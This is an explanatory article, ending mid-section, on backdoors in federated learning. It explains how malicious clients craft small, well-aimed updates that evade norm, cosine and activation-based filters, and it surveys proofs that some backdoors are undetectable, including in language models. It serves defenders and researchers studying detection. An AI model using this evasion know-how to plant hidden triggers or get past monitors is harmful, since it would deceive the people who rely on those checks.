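# Combining parameter and feature checks against backdoors in federated learning

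## How federated learning, backdoors and server-side filters work

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its owners. A central server sends the model to many clients, such as phones or hospitals. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends back the result, and the server averages the results into a new shared model. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) proposed the method for data such as typed messages and personal photographs, which is often too private or too large to collect in one place.

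Because the server never sees the data, it cannot check what a client trained on. A malicious client can therefore plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that makes the model give an answer the attacker chose when an input contains a certain mark, called the trigger. Many servers use filters, which remove or down-weight suspicious submissions before averaging. Most filters rely on parameter checks, which use only the submitted numbers to measure the size or direction of a change. Feature checks instead run each submitted model on a few sample inputs and compare the resulting internal activations. Several recent filters use both kinds of check because some backdoors get past parameter checks.

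### One round of training

Take a federation of 100 clients from which the server samples 10 in each round. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *BackFed*, a benchmark suite for federated backdoors, use these numbers for their main image experiments. At the start of round $t$ the server holds the global model $w_t$, a long list of numbers called parameters, and sends it to the ten sampled clients. Client $i$ trains it on local data and ends up with its own model $w_i$. The difference, $\Delta_i = w_i - w_t$, is the client's update. The server adds the average update to the global model:

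$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\Delta_i$$

Then the server draws a new sample of clients and starts again. The original version, which McMahan and colleagues named federated averaging, weights each client by its share of the training examples rather than by a flat 1/10. Security experiments often use the flat weight, because a malicious client could otherwise overstate the size of its dataset to gain influence. Many implementations also multiply the average by a server learning rate, which sets how far the global model moves in one round.

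A single large update can strongly affect an average. If nine clients each move a parameter by +0.1 and the tenth moves it by −0.9, the parameter does not change.

### What a backdoor does

A backdoored model has to do two things. Write $f(x)$ for the model's answer to input $x$, $y$ for the correct answer, $\tau$ for the trigger and $y_t$ for the attacker's chosen answer. Obioma, Sun and Mustafa (2025), in *Defending the Edge*, put the two goals as

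$$f(x) \approx y \ \text{ on clean inputs}, \qquad f(x+\tau) \approx y_t \ \text{ on triggered inputs.}$$

The trigger can be a small patch of coloured pixels or something that occurs naturally in the scene. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a classifier that labels every car with a racing stripe as a bird.

Each goal has its own measure. Main accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model gets right. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs for which the model gives the attacker's chosen answer. A successful backdoor has a high ASR but barely changes main accuracy, so a server that tests only main accuracy will not detect it.

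Even a model that nobody has poisoned can have an ASR above zero. CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes that most of these experiments use, has 1,000 test images per class. If the attacker's target class is "bird" and the tester adds the trigger to all 10,000 test images, a clean model still scores about 10%, because it labels the real birds correctly. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (Subramanian, Khan and Islam, 2026) therefore leaves out images that already belong to the target class. ASR can still be above zero after that, because a trigger tuned to the model may fool it without any poisoning. Dao and colleagues saw ASR of up to 60% on CIFAR-10 before the poisoning had begun. ASR also varies from round to round, so papers average it over several rounds. BackFed uses the last 30 rounds of the attack, and *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* uses the last 100 rounds of the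 run.

The first papers on backdoors in federated learning date from 2018. Bagdasaryan and colleagues reported that one malicious client, in a single round, could bring the global model to 100% accuracy on the backdoor task. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, 8 malicious ones were enough to reach 50% backdoor accuracy. *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2018) also studied a single attacker. In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) were more sceptical. In their experiments with handwriting from 3,383 people, the attack weakened once malicious clients made up less than 1% of the total, and capping the length of updates limited it considerably.

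### The attacker and the server

In the usual threat model, the attacker fully controls a minority of clients. The attacker chooses their training data and procedure, can edit each trained model before sending it, and can change tactics between rounds. Malicious clients may also work together. The attacker cannot change the server's averaging rule or how honest clients train.

Even when most clients are honest, attackers can outnumber honest clients in a single round. Sun and colleagues point out that when clients are sampled at random, the number of malicious clients per round follows a hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing without replacement. With 10 malicious clients among 100 and a sample of 10, about 33% of rounds contain no attacker, 41% contain one and 26% contain two or more. With 40 malicious clients and the same sample size, attackers outnumber honest clients in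 about 15% of rounds. In those rounds, a filter that treats the majority as normal would judge updates by the wrong standard.

The server is honest and sees each client's update but not the client's data. This assumes that encryption does not hide the individual updates. In BackFed, the server has no clean data, on the grounds that such data would undermine the privacy that federated learning is meant to protect. *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) allows the server a small clean dataset, 1% to 4% of the total. Its attacker also knows the defence, its settings and the honest updates of the current round, whereas the attacker in BackFed knows neither the server's rule nor anything about the other clients. These differences make results from the two settings hard to compare directly.

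### The measures that filters use

Parameter checks treat an update as a vector, that is, as an arrow in a space with one dimension per parameter. Three measures do most of the work. For updates $a$ and $b$, the Euclidean norm is the length of the arrow, the Euclidean distance is the gap between the tips of two arrows, and the cosine similarity compares their directions:

$$\|a\| = \sqrt{\sum_k a_k^2}, \qquad \|a-b\| = \sqrt{\sum_k (a_k-b_k)^2}, \qquad \cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_k a_k b_k}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

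Cosine similarity is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for arrows that point in opposite ways. Suppose a model has only three parameters and a typical honest update is (1, 2, 2). Here is how four submissions compare with that update.

| Update | Norm | Distance from (1, 2, 2) | Cosine with (1, 2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 2) | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| (2, 4, 4) | 6 | 3 | 1 |
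| (2, 1, −2) | 3 | 4.24 | 0 |
| (2, 2, 1) | 3 | 1.41 | 0.89 |

A norm check catches (2, 4, 4) but would pass (2, 1, −2), while a cosine check does the reverse. The last update looks fairly ordinary on all three measures, although it still differs from the honest one. Real updates have far more entries. The small image classifier that Subramanian and colleagues use in their experiments has about 270,000 parameters, and each measure reduces an update of that size to one number.

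The server needs a cut-off to turn a score into a decision. A common choice is based on the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median of the scores' distances from their own median. Unlike the mean and the standard deviation, neither changes much when a few scores are extreme. For example, if five updates have norms of 2.8, 2.9, 3.0, 3.2 and 6.0, the median is 3.0 and the MAD is 0.2. Subramanian and colleagues set several of their cut-offs at the median plus 3 × 1.4826 × MAD, where the factor 1.4826 puts the MAD on the same scale as a standard deviation for bell-shaped data. In this example the cut-off is 3.9, so the update with norm 6.0 fails.

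Feature checks need a probe set, a small collection of samples that the server runs through every submitted model. For each sample the server records the activations, the numbers that the model's internal units produce, usually at the penultimate layer. This is the last hidden layer before the output, where the network has already turned pixels into the features it will classify by. With $n$ samples and $d$ units, client $i$'s activations form a matrix with one row per sample:

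$$H_i = \begin{bmatrix} h_i(x_1) \\ \vdots \\ h_i(x_n) \end{bmatrix} \in \mathbb{R}^{n \times d}, \qquad \|H_i - H_{\text{global}}\|_F = \sqrt{\sum_{j,k}\left(H_i[j,k]-H_{\text{global}}[j,k]\right)^2}$$

The expression on the right, the Frobenius norm, is the ordinary Euclidean norm applied to all entries of the matrix. It measures how far local training has moved the features. For example, with one probe sample and a three-unit layer, if the global model gives (2, 0, 1) and the client's model gives (1, 2, 3), the change is (−1, 2, 2) and its norm is 3. Obioma and colleagues use 64 samples. None of them carries the trigger, because the server's operator does not know what it is. A feature check can therefore work only if planting a backdoor also changes how the model represents ordinary inputs.

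### Uneven data and honest outliers

Both kinds of check look for clients that differ from the rest, but honest clients also differ from one another. Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) when every client's examples come from the same source. Federated data are usually non-IID; for example, one person may photograph dogs and another food. Bagdasaryan and colleagues note that local datasets are small as well as different, so local models overfit them and drift away from the global model. Averaging the updates evens out this drift, but a filter has to check them before they are averaged.

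Experiments imitate such unevenness with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of drawing random proportions that add up to one. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, draw each client's class proportions as

$$q \sim \text{Dir}(\alpha p)$$

where $p$ is the class mix of the whole population. As α grows without limit, every client's mix approaches $p$. As α approaches zero, each client holds a single class. They split CIFAR-10 among 100 clients with 500 images each. Under their formula a class that makes up 10% of the population has a standard deviation across clients of about 3 percentage points at α = 100 and about 24 points at α = 0.5. Backdoor papers mostly choose values between 0.2 and 0.9. The same α does not always mean the same difficulty, because some splits also let the size of the datasets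 vary.

*Coward* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) measured what this does to a norm check. The experiment used CIFAR-10 at α = 0.3 and sampled 10 of 100 clients per round, one of the 100 being malicious. The malicious client's updates were slightly shorter than those of most honest clients, and their direction was unremarkable. Detectors tended to misjudge the honest clients with the longest and most variable updates. An honest client with unusual data pulls the model away from where most other clients' updates move it, and from the server's side an attacker does the same.

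Uneven data also make the real attacker harder to catch, because they raise the cut-off. If the five norms in the earlier example were 1.5, 2.2, 3.0, 4.6 and 6.0, the median would still be 3.0, but the MAD would rise from 0.2 to 1.5 and the cut-off from 3.9 to 9.7, so the update with norm 6.0 would now pass. Comparing behaviour instead of parameters does not remove the problem. *Receiver-Domain Behavioral Probing for Backdoor-Resilient Federated GPS Spoofing Detection in UAV Networks* (2026) tested a filter for drones that compares clients' responses to probe data, again scaled by the MAD. With IID data, it flagged every malicious submission. With mild skew it flagged 8%, and with moderate skew it flagged none. In the skewed settings, the filter did little better than plain averaging, while taking the median of each parameter instead of the mean, without any filter, blocked more than half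 of the backdoor's effect.

Wrongful rejections also fall unevenly on honest clients. Subramanian and colleagues, whose filter combines many parameter measures, found that five client datasets accounted for 6.5% of honest appearances across six experiments but 33.2% of wrongful rejections. The filter rejected those clients 69.2% of the time, against 13.5% for honest clients overall. In a separate test at α = 0.3, the five most-rejected clients had a largest class of 43.3% on average, against 45.9% in the population, and their labels were about as varied as other clients'. Label skew alone therefore does not explain which clients get rejected, and a simulation that varies only the label mix may miss part of the problem. Main accuracy in that test fell by only half a point, which gave little sign that a few clients had almost no influence on the model.

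*From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review of the field, advises filtering more cautiously on non-IID data and combining the filter with limits on the effect of any single update.

### Scoring a filter

Three rates describe how well a filter separates malicious updates from honest ones. Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of malicious updates that the filter flags. The false positive rate is the share of honest updates that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged updates that are malicious.

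*FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026) reports results for FLAME, a well-known filter that groups updates by direction, on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, 4 of them malicious, at α = 0.5. FLAME flagged nearly every attacker and about 32% of the honest clients. In a typical round, it would flag all 4 attackers and 5 of the 16 honest clients, for a recall of 100% and a precision of 4 in 9, or 44%. If only 1 client in 10 were malicious and the error rates stayed the same, FLAME would flag about 3 honest clients for every attacker, and precision would drop to roughly 25%. Precision therefore depends on the share of clients that are malicious, so comparing it across papers with different shares is misleading.

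A filter can easily reach high recall if it rejects many honest clients too. In the same comparison, a variant of another filter, Snowball, also caught every attacker on CIFAR-10, but it did so by rejecting nearly 88% of the honest clients, and main accuracy fell from about 90% under plain averaging to 55%. FLAME reduced accuracy less on CIFAR-10, but on the harder CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it lowered main accuracy from about 70% to 57%. Wrongful rejections don't account for all of that loss, because FLAME also adds random noise to the model.

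False positive rates are easy to misread because papers measure them over different rounds. Dao and colleagues count false alarms only in rounds without an attacker, while Subramanian and colleagues include every honest submission in the run, even those made during an attack.

### The other defences

Filters are one of three families of defence that *FAROS* (2026) distinguishes by whether they act before, during or after averaging. Dao and colleagues add a fourth, in which the clients themselves train in a way that better resists backdoors.

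Robust averaging rules accept all updates but limit what any one of them can do. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each parameter, so that values of 1, 2 and 9 give 2 instead of the mean, 4. Norm clipping shortens any update longer than a limit $M$:

$$\Delta_i \;\rightarrow\; \frac{\Delta_i}{\max(1,\ \|\Delta_i\|/M)}$$

With $M = 3$, the update (2, 4, 4) becomes (1, 2, 2). Sun and colleagues tried this with one attacker in every round. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2. A limit of 3 stopped the attack and barely reduced accuracy on the main task, while a limit of 5 stopped it only after they added a little random noise. The limit has to be close to the lengths of honest updates, which is easier when honest clients resemble each other.

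Removal defences repair the global model after averaging. For example, the server can fine-tune the model, training it a little further on clean data so that the backdoor fades. Fenaux and colleagues fine-tuned on 2,000 clean images, fewer than the average client held, and removed a simple backdoor that one malicious client out of 20 had planted. The method requires clean data, and too much fine-tuning can damage main accuracy.

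In practice the families overlap. FLAME first discards suspicious updates, then clips the remaining ones to the median length and adds noise. Obioma and colleagues shrink flagged updates and average them in with the rest instead of discarding them, so wrongly flagged clients and attackers both keep a little influence.

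## Why an ordinary-looking update can carry a backdoor

An attacker wants the model to respond to a trigger. A parameter check measures something else, the length or direction of the update that the attacker sends, so an update can pass the check and still plant the backdoor. The argument for adding a feature check has four premises:

1. A filter reduces each update, which may have millions of entries, to a few numbers.
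2. Honest updates vary widely in those numbers.
3. A small change to the parameters can make a model respond to a trigger, if the change has a suitable direction.
4. The same change alters the model's activations on ordinary inputs.

If the first three are true, parameter checks will miss some backdoors. Whether a feature check can catch them depends on the fourth, and the evidence for that is mixed.

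### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from an experiment. Suppose a malicious client's update has two parts. The honest part $u$ has norm 1 and is what ordinary training would produce. The added part $v$ has norm 0.3 and is at right angles to $u$. The whole update then has norm

$$\|u+v\| = \sqrt{1^2 + 0.3^2} \approx 1.044$$

Let $z$ be another client's honest update, also with norm 1, whose cosine with $u$ is 0.20. If $v$ is at right angles to $z$ as well, the cosine falls slightly:

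$$\cos(u+v,\,z) = \frac{0.20}{1.044} \approx 0.192$$

Suppose the norms of honest updates have a standard deviation of 0.10 and their cosines have a standard deviation of 0.05. The added part has then moved the norm by less than half a standard deviation and the cosine by about a sixth of a standard deviation. With a cut-off at three standard deviations, the update passes both checks.

A small update can have a large effect on triggered inputs. The trigger margin is the model's score for the attacker's class minus its score for the correct class on a triggered input. When the margin is above zero, the attacker's class scores higher. The gradient $g$ of this margin gives how fast the margin rises with each parameter, so a small parameter change $v$ shifts the margin by about $g \cdot v$. If $v$ has norm 0.3 and $g$ has norm 20 and points the same way, the margin rises by about 20 × 0.3 = 6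 on the attacker's own model. The server averages ten updates, so the global model's margin rises by about 0.6 a round. A margin that started at −6 would reach zero after about ten such rounds, provided that honest updates did not push it back down.

The effect of $v$ on the margin comes almost entirely from its direction. In a model with 270,000 parameters, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.002 with $g$, so a random change of norm 0.3 would shift the margin by only about 0.01. A norm check gives this random change and $v$ the same score because their norms are equal.

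Colluding attackers are easier to see. If two malicious clients add the same $v$ to honest parts whose cosine is 0.20, the cosine between their updates becomes

$$\frac{0.20 + 0.3^2}{1.09} \approx 0.266$$

That is 1.3 standard deviations above the honest average. It would pass a three-deviation cut-off, but a larger group would form a noticeable cluster. Obioma and colleagues saw this pattern over 50 rounds with 3 malicious clients among 10, where the malicious pairs were more alike on average than the honest pairs.

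### How much a filter leaves out

Suppose the server computes an update's norm and its cosine with each of the nine other updates in the round. If the update has 270,000 parameters, an attacker can keep these ten numbers fixed, to a first approximation, and still change the update in 269,990 independent directions. A few more measures of the same kind would barely reduce the number of directions.

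Giving the filter every parameter does not necessarily help. In *Two Heads Are Better than One*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2025) use k-means to cluster models by their full lists of weights, together with each model's summed cosines and distances to the other models. K-means groups models by Euclidean distance, so an added part of norm 0.3 still affects the grouping only through its length, not through what it does to the model. Filters that compare signs parameter by parameter, or look at single layers, keep more detail.

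### How much honest updates vary

Studies differ on how closely the directions of honest updates align. *On Large-Cohort Training for Federated Learning* (2021) measured the cosines between 50 clients' updates per round on text from the programming forum Stack Overflow. On average the updates were almost at right angles to each other, and other tasks gave similar results. In *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023), by contrast, honest clients sent updates in almost identical directions when their data was IID, and in less similar directions when it was not. When clients sent a single gradient instead of the result of several local training steps, the cosines varied widely even with IID data, and many were negative. Differences in data and training procedure probably explain most of the disagreement.

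To hide, an attacker needs the cosines between honest updates to be spread out, not just low on average. If every honest pair had a cosine between 0.01 and 0.03, the two colluders in the example would stand out with a cosine of about 0.10. The 2023 experiments tested the effect of spread directly, though with an attack meant to ruin accuracy rather than plant a backdoor. That attack hides within the variation among honest updates. Larger training batches, up to 2,500 examples, reduced this variation and helped several robust averaging rules resist the attack, but only one reached acceptable accuracy.

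*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020) proves a limit that no averaging rule can beat. Let $\delta$ be the malicious share of clients and let $\zeta^2$ bound the average squared gap between an honest client's gradient and the honest mean. For any training algorithm, there are cases in which the final model's squared gradient, which would be zero at the best model, is at least of order

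$$\delta\,\zeta^2$$

An honest client with rare data can send the same update as an attacker, so the server cannot always distinguish the two by their updates. This limit disappears if the model has enough parameters to fit every honest client's data at once, because honest gradients then shrink together as training goes on. Having enough parameters helps less against backdoors, because a model can fit all the honest data and also respond to a trigger that appears in none of it.

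Limiting the attacker's total influence can also leave room for a backdoor. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning* (2026) scores a defence by κ, which limits how far the server's final update can be from the average of the honest ones. κ is zero when the filter removes every malicious update and keeps every honest one. A small κ does not guarantee a small backdoor. In the worked example, the added part moves the average by only 0.03 but raises the trigger margin by 0.6. Fenaux and colleagues build a fuller theory on such deviations, which comes up again in the discussion of attackers who know the defence.

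The server could accept a narrower range of updates, but it would then reject more updates from honest clients with unusual data. In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) gave photographs of Southwest Airlines planes to one attacker, who labelled them "truck", and to ten honest clients, who labelled them correctly. Krum, a rule that keeps only the update closest to its neighbours, never selected an update from any of the eleven clients. Multi-Krum, which keeps several updates, occasionally accepted updates from the honest clients, but only when more than one of them took part in the same round.

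### How small the change can be

Wang and colleagues also prove that a backdoor can need only a small change to the weights. Their theorem starts from adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a clean model answer wrongly. Suppose that alterations of size at most $\varepsilon$ would fool the model on $k$ rare inputs. Then some change $V$ to the weights of one layer fools it on the same inputs without altering them, and the size of the change satisfies

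$$\|V\| \le \varepsilon\,\frac{\sqrt{k}}{\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of the layer's input activations on the clean and rare inputs together. It is close to zero when one input's activations are nearly a linear combination of the others'. For example, with $\varepsilon = 0.5$, $k = 25$ and $\rho = 10$, a change of norm 0.25 is enough. The layer's outputs on the clean inputs do not change.

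The theorem applies only when no input's activations are a linear combination of the others', so the number of inputs cannot exceed the width of the layer. A layer that takes in 512 activations allows at most 512 inputs, but CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. A matching lower bound shows that the change must be large when the rare inputs produce nearly the same activations as clean ones. Small changes therefore work best for inputs that differ clearly from the ordinary data.

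In the same paper's experiments, rare-input backdoors succeeded in image, handwriting and text tasks with 0.5% to 1% of clients malicious. When the attacker kept updates within a tuned norm limit, they got past every defence in the comparison, including norm clipping, Krum and Multi-Krum. Without that limit, training on poisoned data usually produced an update with a large norm, and on CIFAR-10 both Krum and Multi-Krum blocked it. The attacker therefore has to keep the update small deliberately. The attacks also weakened when honest clients held some of the same rare inputs with correct labels, because training on those inputs partly erased the backdoor.

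### When activations reveal the change

Write $h_w(x)$ for the activations that a model with parameters $w$ produces on input $x$. For a small update $\Delta$,

$$h_{w+\Delta}(x) - h_w(x) \approx J(x)\,\Delta$$

The Jacobian $J(x)$ has one row per unit and one column per parameter. Each entry is the rate at which that unit's activation changes with that parameter. For the update in the worked example, the change in activations is $J(x)u + J(x)v$. A feature check can identify the attacker only if $J(x)v$ on the probe samples is large compared with the differences among honest clients.

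For example, suppose a single unit multiplies three inputs by three weights and adds up the results. The third input is 0 on clean images, and the trigger sets it to 1. If $v$ raises the third weight by 2, the activation rises by 2 on triggered images and stays the same on clean ones, so a probe set without the trigger does not reveal the change. If some ordinary images contain a faint version of the trigger pattern, with a third input of 0.1, the activation on those images rises by 0.2, and the change is detectable with a probe set that includes them.

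A clean probe set can also fail to reveal a change for other reasons. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero whenever their total input is negative. If a unit outputs zero on every probe sample, small changes to its incoming weights do not affect its output on those samples. If the attacker changes only the output layer, the penultimate activations stay the same, though a parameter check could still detect the change.

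A probe set gives the server many more numbers than a norm and a few cosines. With 64 samples and a layer of 64 units, the server gets 4,096 activations per model. But to a first approximation, the parameters of a 270,000-parameter model can still change in at least 265,904 independent directions without affecting any of those activations. In practice, a network uses the same weights for clean and triggered images, so a change that strengthens the response to a trigger often alters some clean activations too, by an amount that has to be measured experimentally.

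Lyu and colleagues compared the activations of pairs of models layer by layer. With IID data, activations were usually most similar between two honest models, less similar between two malicious ones, and least similar between an honest and a malicious one. With non-IID data the gaps shrank, but the groups generally remained separable. This supports the idea that backdoors alter activations.

Obioma and colleagues report less favourable results. Some malicious clients' activations scored as similar to honest clients' on centred kernel alignment, which measures how similarly two networks arrange the same samples. Malicious and honest clients also overlapped in a two-dimensional plot of how each client shifted the activations. The plot could hide a separation in other dimensions, so the overlap doesn't prove that the activations carry no signal. Obioma and colleagues' own filter looks for unusually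 low variance instead of unusual positions.

Several attackers can also make each other harder to find. *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* (2025) scores each client with the local outlier factor, which compares how isolated a point is with how isolated its neighbours are. Some malicious clients stood out much less than others, so a single pass with a fixed cut-off either missed some of them or rejected honest clients. The paper proposes removing the clearest outliers, recomputing the scores and repeating. It proves that removing some attackers raises the minimum score of those that remain.

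### Whether activations add information

A sceptic might object that a feature check cannot tell the server anything new, because the server computes the activations from the same parameters it already has. Information theory has a precise version of this objection, the data processing inequality:

$$I(t(X);\,Y) \le I(X;\,Y)$$

Here $X$ is the submitted model, $Y$ is whether it is malicious, and $I$ measures how much information one variable gives about the other. No calculation $t$ that the server applies to $X$ can give more information about $Y$ than $X$ already contains.

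The objection is correct as far as it goes, and it narrows down what a feature check can contribute. One contribution is the probe data, which the submitted parameters do not contain. The other is a form in which a simple rule can use the information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to a limited observer, who can use only prediction rules from some family $\mathcal{V}$:

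$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

Each $H_{\mathcal{V}}$ is the lowest average prediction loss that a rule in the family can reach, without $X$ in the first term and with it in the second. Unlike ordinary mutual information, the difference between the two terms can grow through computation on $X$. For example, an encrypted message and its decryption contain the same information, but only the decryption is useful to someone who cannot break the code. Filters that apply a cut-off to one score form a very limited family, so a good choice of score can matter a great deal. The theory doesn't guarantee that activations are a good choice.

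The Jacobian makes the comparison more exact. Summed over the probe samples $x_j$, the squared size of the activation change is about

$$\sum_j \|J(x_j)\Delta\|^2 = \Delta^{\top}\Big(\sum_j J(x_j)^{\top}J(x_j)\Big)\Delta$$

This is again a squared length of the update, but each direction is now weighted by how strongly it affects the probe activations. To a first approximation, a feature check based on the size of the change is therefore a parameter check in which the probe set determines the weights. In the worked example, suppose that a step along $u$ changes the activations by its own length, while a step along $v$ changes them by ten times its length, at right angles to the first change. The honest part then contributes 1 and the added part 3, for a combined length of 3.16 instead of 1.044, and the attacker stands out. If a step along $v$ does not change the probe activations, the combined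 length is exactly 1 and the feature check does worse than the norm check.

Work outside federated learning shows that the ordinary distance between two networks' parameters can be a poor measure of how differently they behave. *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space* (2018) trained one network from three random starting points. The parameters began far apart and moved further apart, while the outputs began at nearly the same point and developed in similar ways. *Improving robustness and calibration in ensembles with diversity regularization* (2022) gives the example of reordering the filters in a convolutional layer, with matching changes in the adjacent layers, which changes the parameters but not the function. These examples overstate the problem for a federated server, because all its clients start each round from the same global model, so reordered filters should rarely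 arise. But parameter changes of the same size can still affect the model's behaviour by different amounts, depending on their direction.

### What theory says about the limits of detection

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that, without assumptions about the data, a trigger is indistinguishable from a natural feature. This limits every detector, whether it uses parameters or activations. In one experiment they used hats as the trigger for "cat" in an image classifier, and the poisoned training images looked plausible and had correct labels. Triggers can also exist without an attacker. For example, adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make a classifier trained on untouched data answer "tennis ball". Every defence therefore assumes something about the data or the attack. A common assumption is that poisoned and clean examples separate in a network's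 hidden layers, and an attacker who knows this can design an attack that violates it.

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) proves a related limit on detectors that must work for every pair of clean and backdoored data distributions that differ by at least a set amount. If the number of possible inputs is infinite, then for any such detector there is a case in which it does no better than chance. If the number is finite, reliable detection requires a training set that grows roughly with its square root. For colour images of CIFAR-10's size, the required number of training samples has about 3,700 digits. The bound does not depend on how many clean samples the defender holds, so a larger probe set would not help. A detector built for particular kinds of attack can still work. A federated server can also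 compare many models from the same round, which the detector in the theorem cannot do.

Wang and colleagues prove that checking whether a ReLU network matches a reference function on every input is NP-hard, so no known method solves all cases efficiently. This worst-case result does not show that typical backdoors are hard to find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) constructs backdoors that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can detect even with full access to the weights. The construction covers models that learn on top of random features, and the attacker tampers only with the randomness used in training.

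Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extend this to deep networks and remove the limit on the defender's computing power. The honest and backdoored models have almost the same probability distribution, so no test of the weights can reliably tell them apart. The backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs that produce unusually similar outputs. They point out that in one of the 2022 constructions, someone without the secret could produce adversarial examples at least as strong as the owner's. Their own proof requires a first layer of random numbers that training never changes, and later layers that neither stretch nor shrink differences too much. In federated learning the server supplies the starting model, so a malicious client would not normally get to choose that first layer, but whoever supplied the server's initial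 model might.

Detection becomes easier if the defender gets to see a suspicious input. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a game in which chance picks the trigger and the attacker then alters a function so that it gives a different answer on the trigger and on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of other inputs. The defender receives a function and one input, and must decide whether that input is the trigger. With unlimited computing power, the defender wins almost surely if and only if $\varepsilon$ becomes small compared with

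$$\frac{1}{\text{VC dimension}}$$

The VC dimension is the largest number of points that functions of the given type can label in every possible way. The defender predicts the function's answer from its behaviour on random inputs, then compares the prediction with the actual answer. A rarer backdoor affects fewer of those random inputs. Under cryptographic assumptions, this defence fails for sufficiently rich types of function when computing power is limited. A filter in federated learning has a harder task because it must judge a whole model without seeing a triggered input.

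The most encouraging result for defenders is a theorem in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026). If an attacker installs a backdoor only through the labels of poisoned training examples, a defender with full access to the model and as many labelled trigger examples as the attacker used can recover the trigger rule by running the same training procedure. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters matched the theory: the attack and the reconstruction both succeeded when the rule depended on a single secret position in the input, and both stayed at chance level when the secret made the rule cryptographically hard to learn. However, a federated server normally has no labelled trigger examples while it filters updates, and a malicious client can also edit its model's weights directly, which the theorem does not cover.

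## Benchmark tests of filters that read only parameters

Most experimental comparisons of how often filters miss backdoors include norm clipping, Krum and its variant Multi-Krum, FLAME, and the robust learning rate. These defences use different properties of an update, such as its length, its distance from other updates, its angle or its signs, so they fail in different circumstances.

### How each rule decides

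Norm clipping shortens any update longer than a limit $M$. Many versions then add random noise with standard deviation $\sigma M$ to the average (Ozdayi, Kantarcioglu and Gel, 2020, *Defending against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate*). Clipping never rejects an update, so a malicious update of length $M$ or less keeps its full weight in the average, and only the noise counteracts it.

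Krum goes by distance. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, give each update the score

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N(i)} \|\Delta_i - \Delta_j\|^2$$

where $N(i)$ contains the $n-f-2$ updates closest to $\Delta_i$, $n$ is the number of updates in the round and $f$ is the number of malicious updates the server prepares for. Krum uses the update with the lowest score and ignores all the others. The score leaves out distant updates because a few attackers with extreme values could otherwise shift the overall centre towards an accomplice. Multi-Krum averages several of the lowest-scoring updates instead of using just one. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) makes a small change to the scoring that raises the number of attackers the rule can tolerate from fewer than $(n-2)/2$ to fewer than $n/2$.

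Suppose seven clients send updates with a single parameter, and the server sets $f = 1$, so that each score is the sum of squared distances to the four nearest neighbours. Six honest clients send 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5 and 1.9, and an attacker sends 5.0. Krum selects 1.2, which has the lowest score, 0.15. The attacker's score is about 50, so a Multi-Krum server that drops one update drops the attacker's. If the attacker sends 1.25 instead, its score is 0.09, while the honest client that sent 1.9 has a score of 1.43. Multi-Krum then drops that client's update and keeps the attacker's.

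Blanchard and colleagues' proof for Krum assumes that honest clients draw their gradients independently from the same distribution, and that the standard deviation of those gradients is small compared with the length of the true gradient. For ten clients and one attacker, the standard deviation must be less than about 21% of that length. If honest updates all have the same length, their average cosine must then exceed about 0.96, whereas the worked example in the previous section used 0.20. Even when these conditions hold, the proof guarantees only that training makes progress on the main task, not that the model has no backdoor.

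FLAME combines a filter with clipping and noise. Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *FLAME*, set out these steps for each round:

1. The server computes the cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine similarity, between every pair of submitted models.
2. A clustering method called HDBSCAN looks for a dense group that contains more than half of the models. With ten clients, the group must have at least six members. The server discards every model outside it.
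3. The server clips the remaining updates to $S$, the median length of all submitted updates, including the discarded ones.
4. It averages the clipped updates and adds noise with standard deviation $\lambda S$, where $\lambda = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}$. The constants $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ come from differential privacy, a theory of how much noise hides the effect of individual data points.

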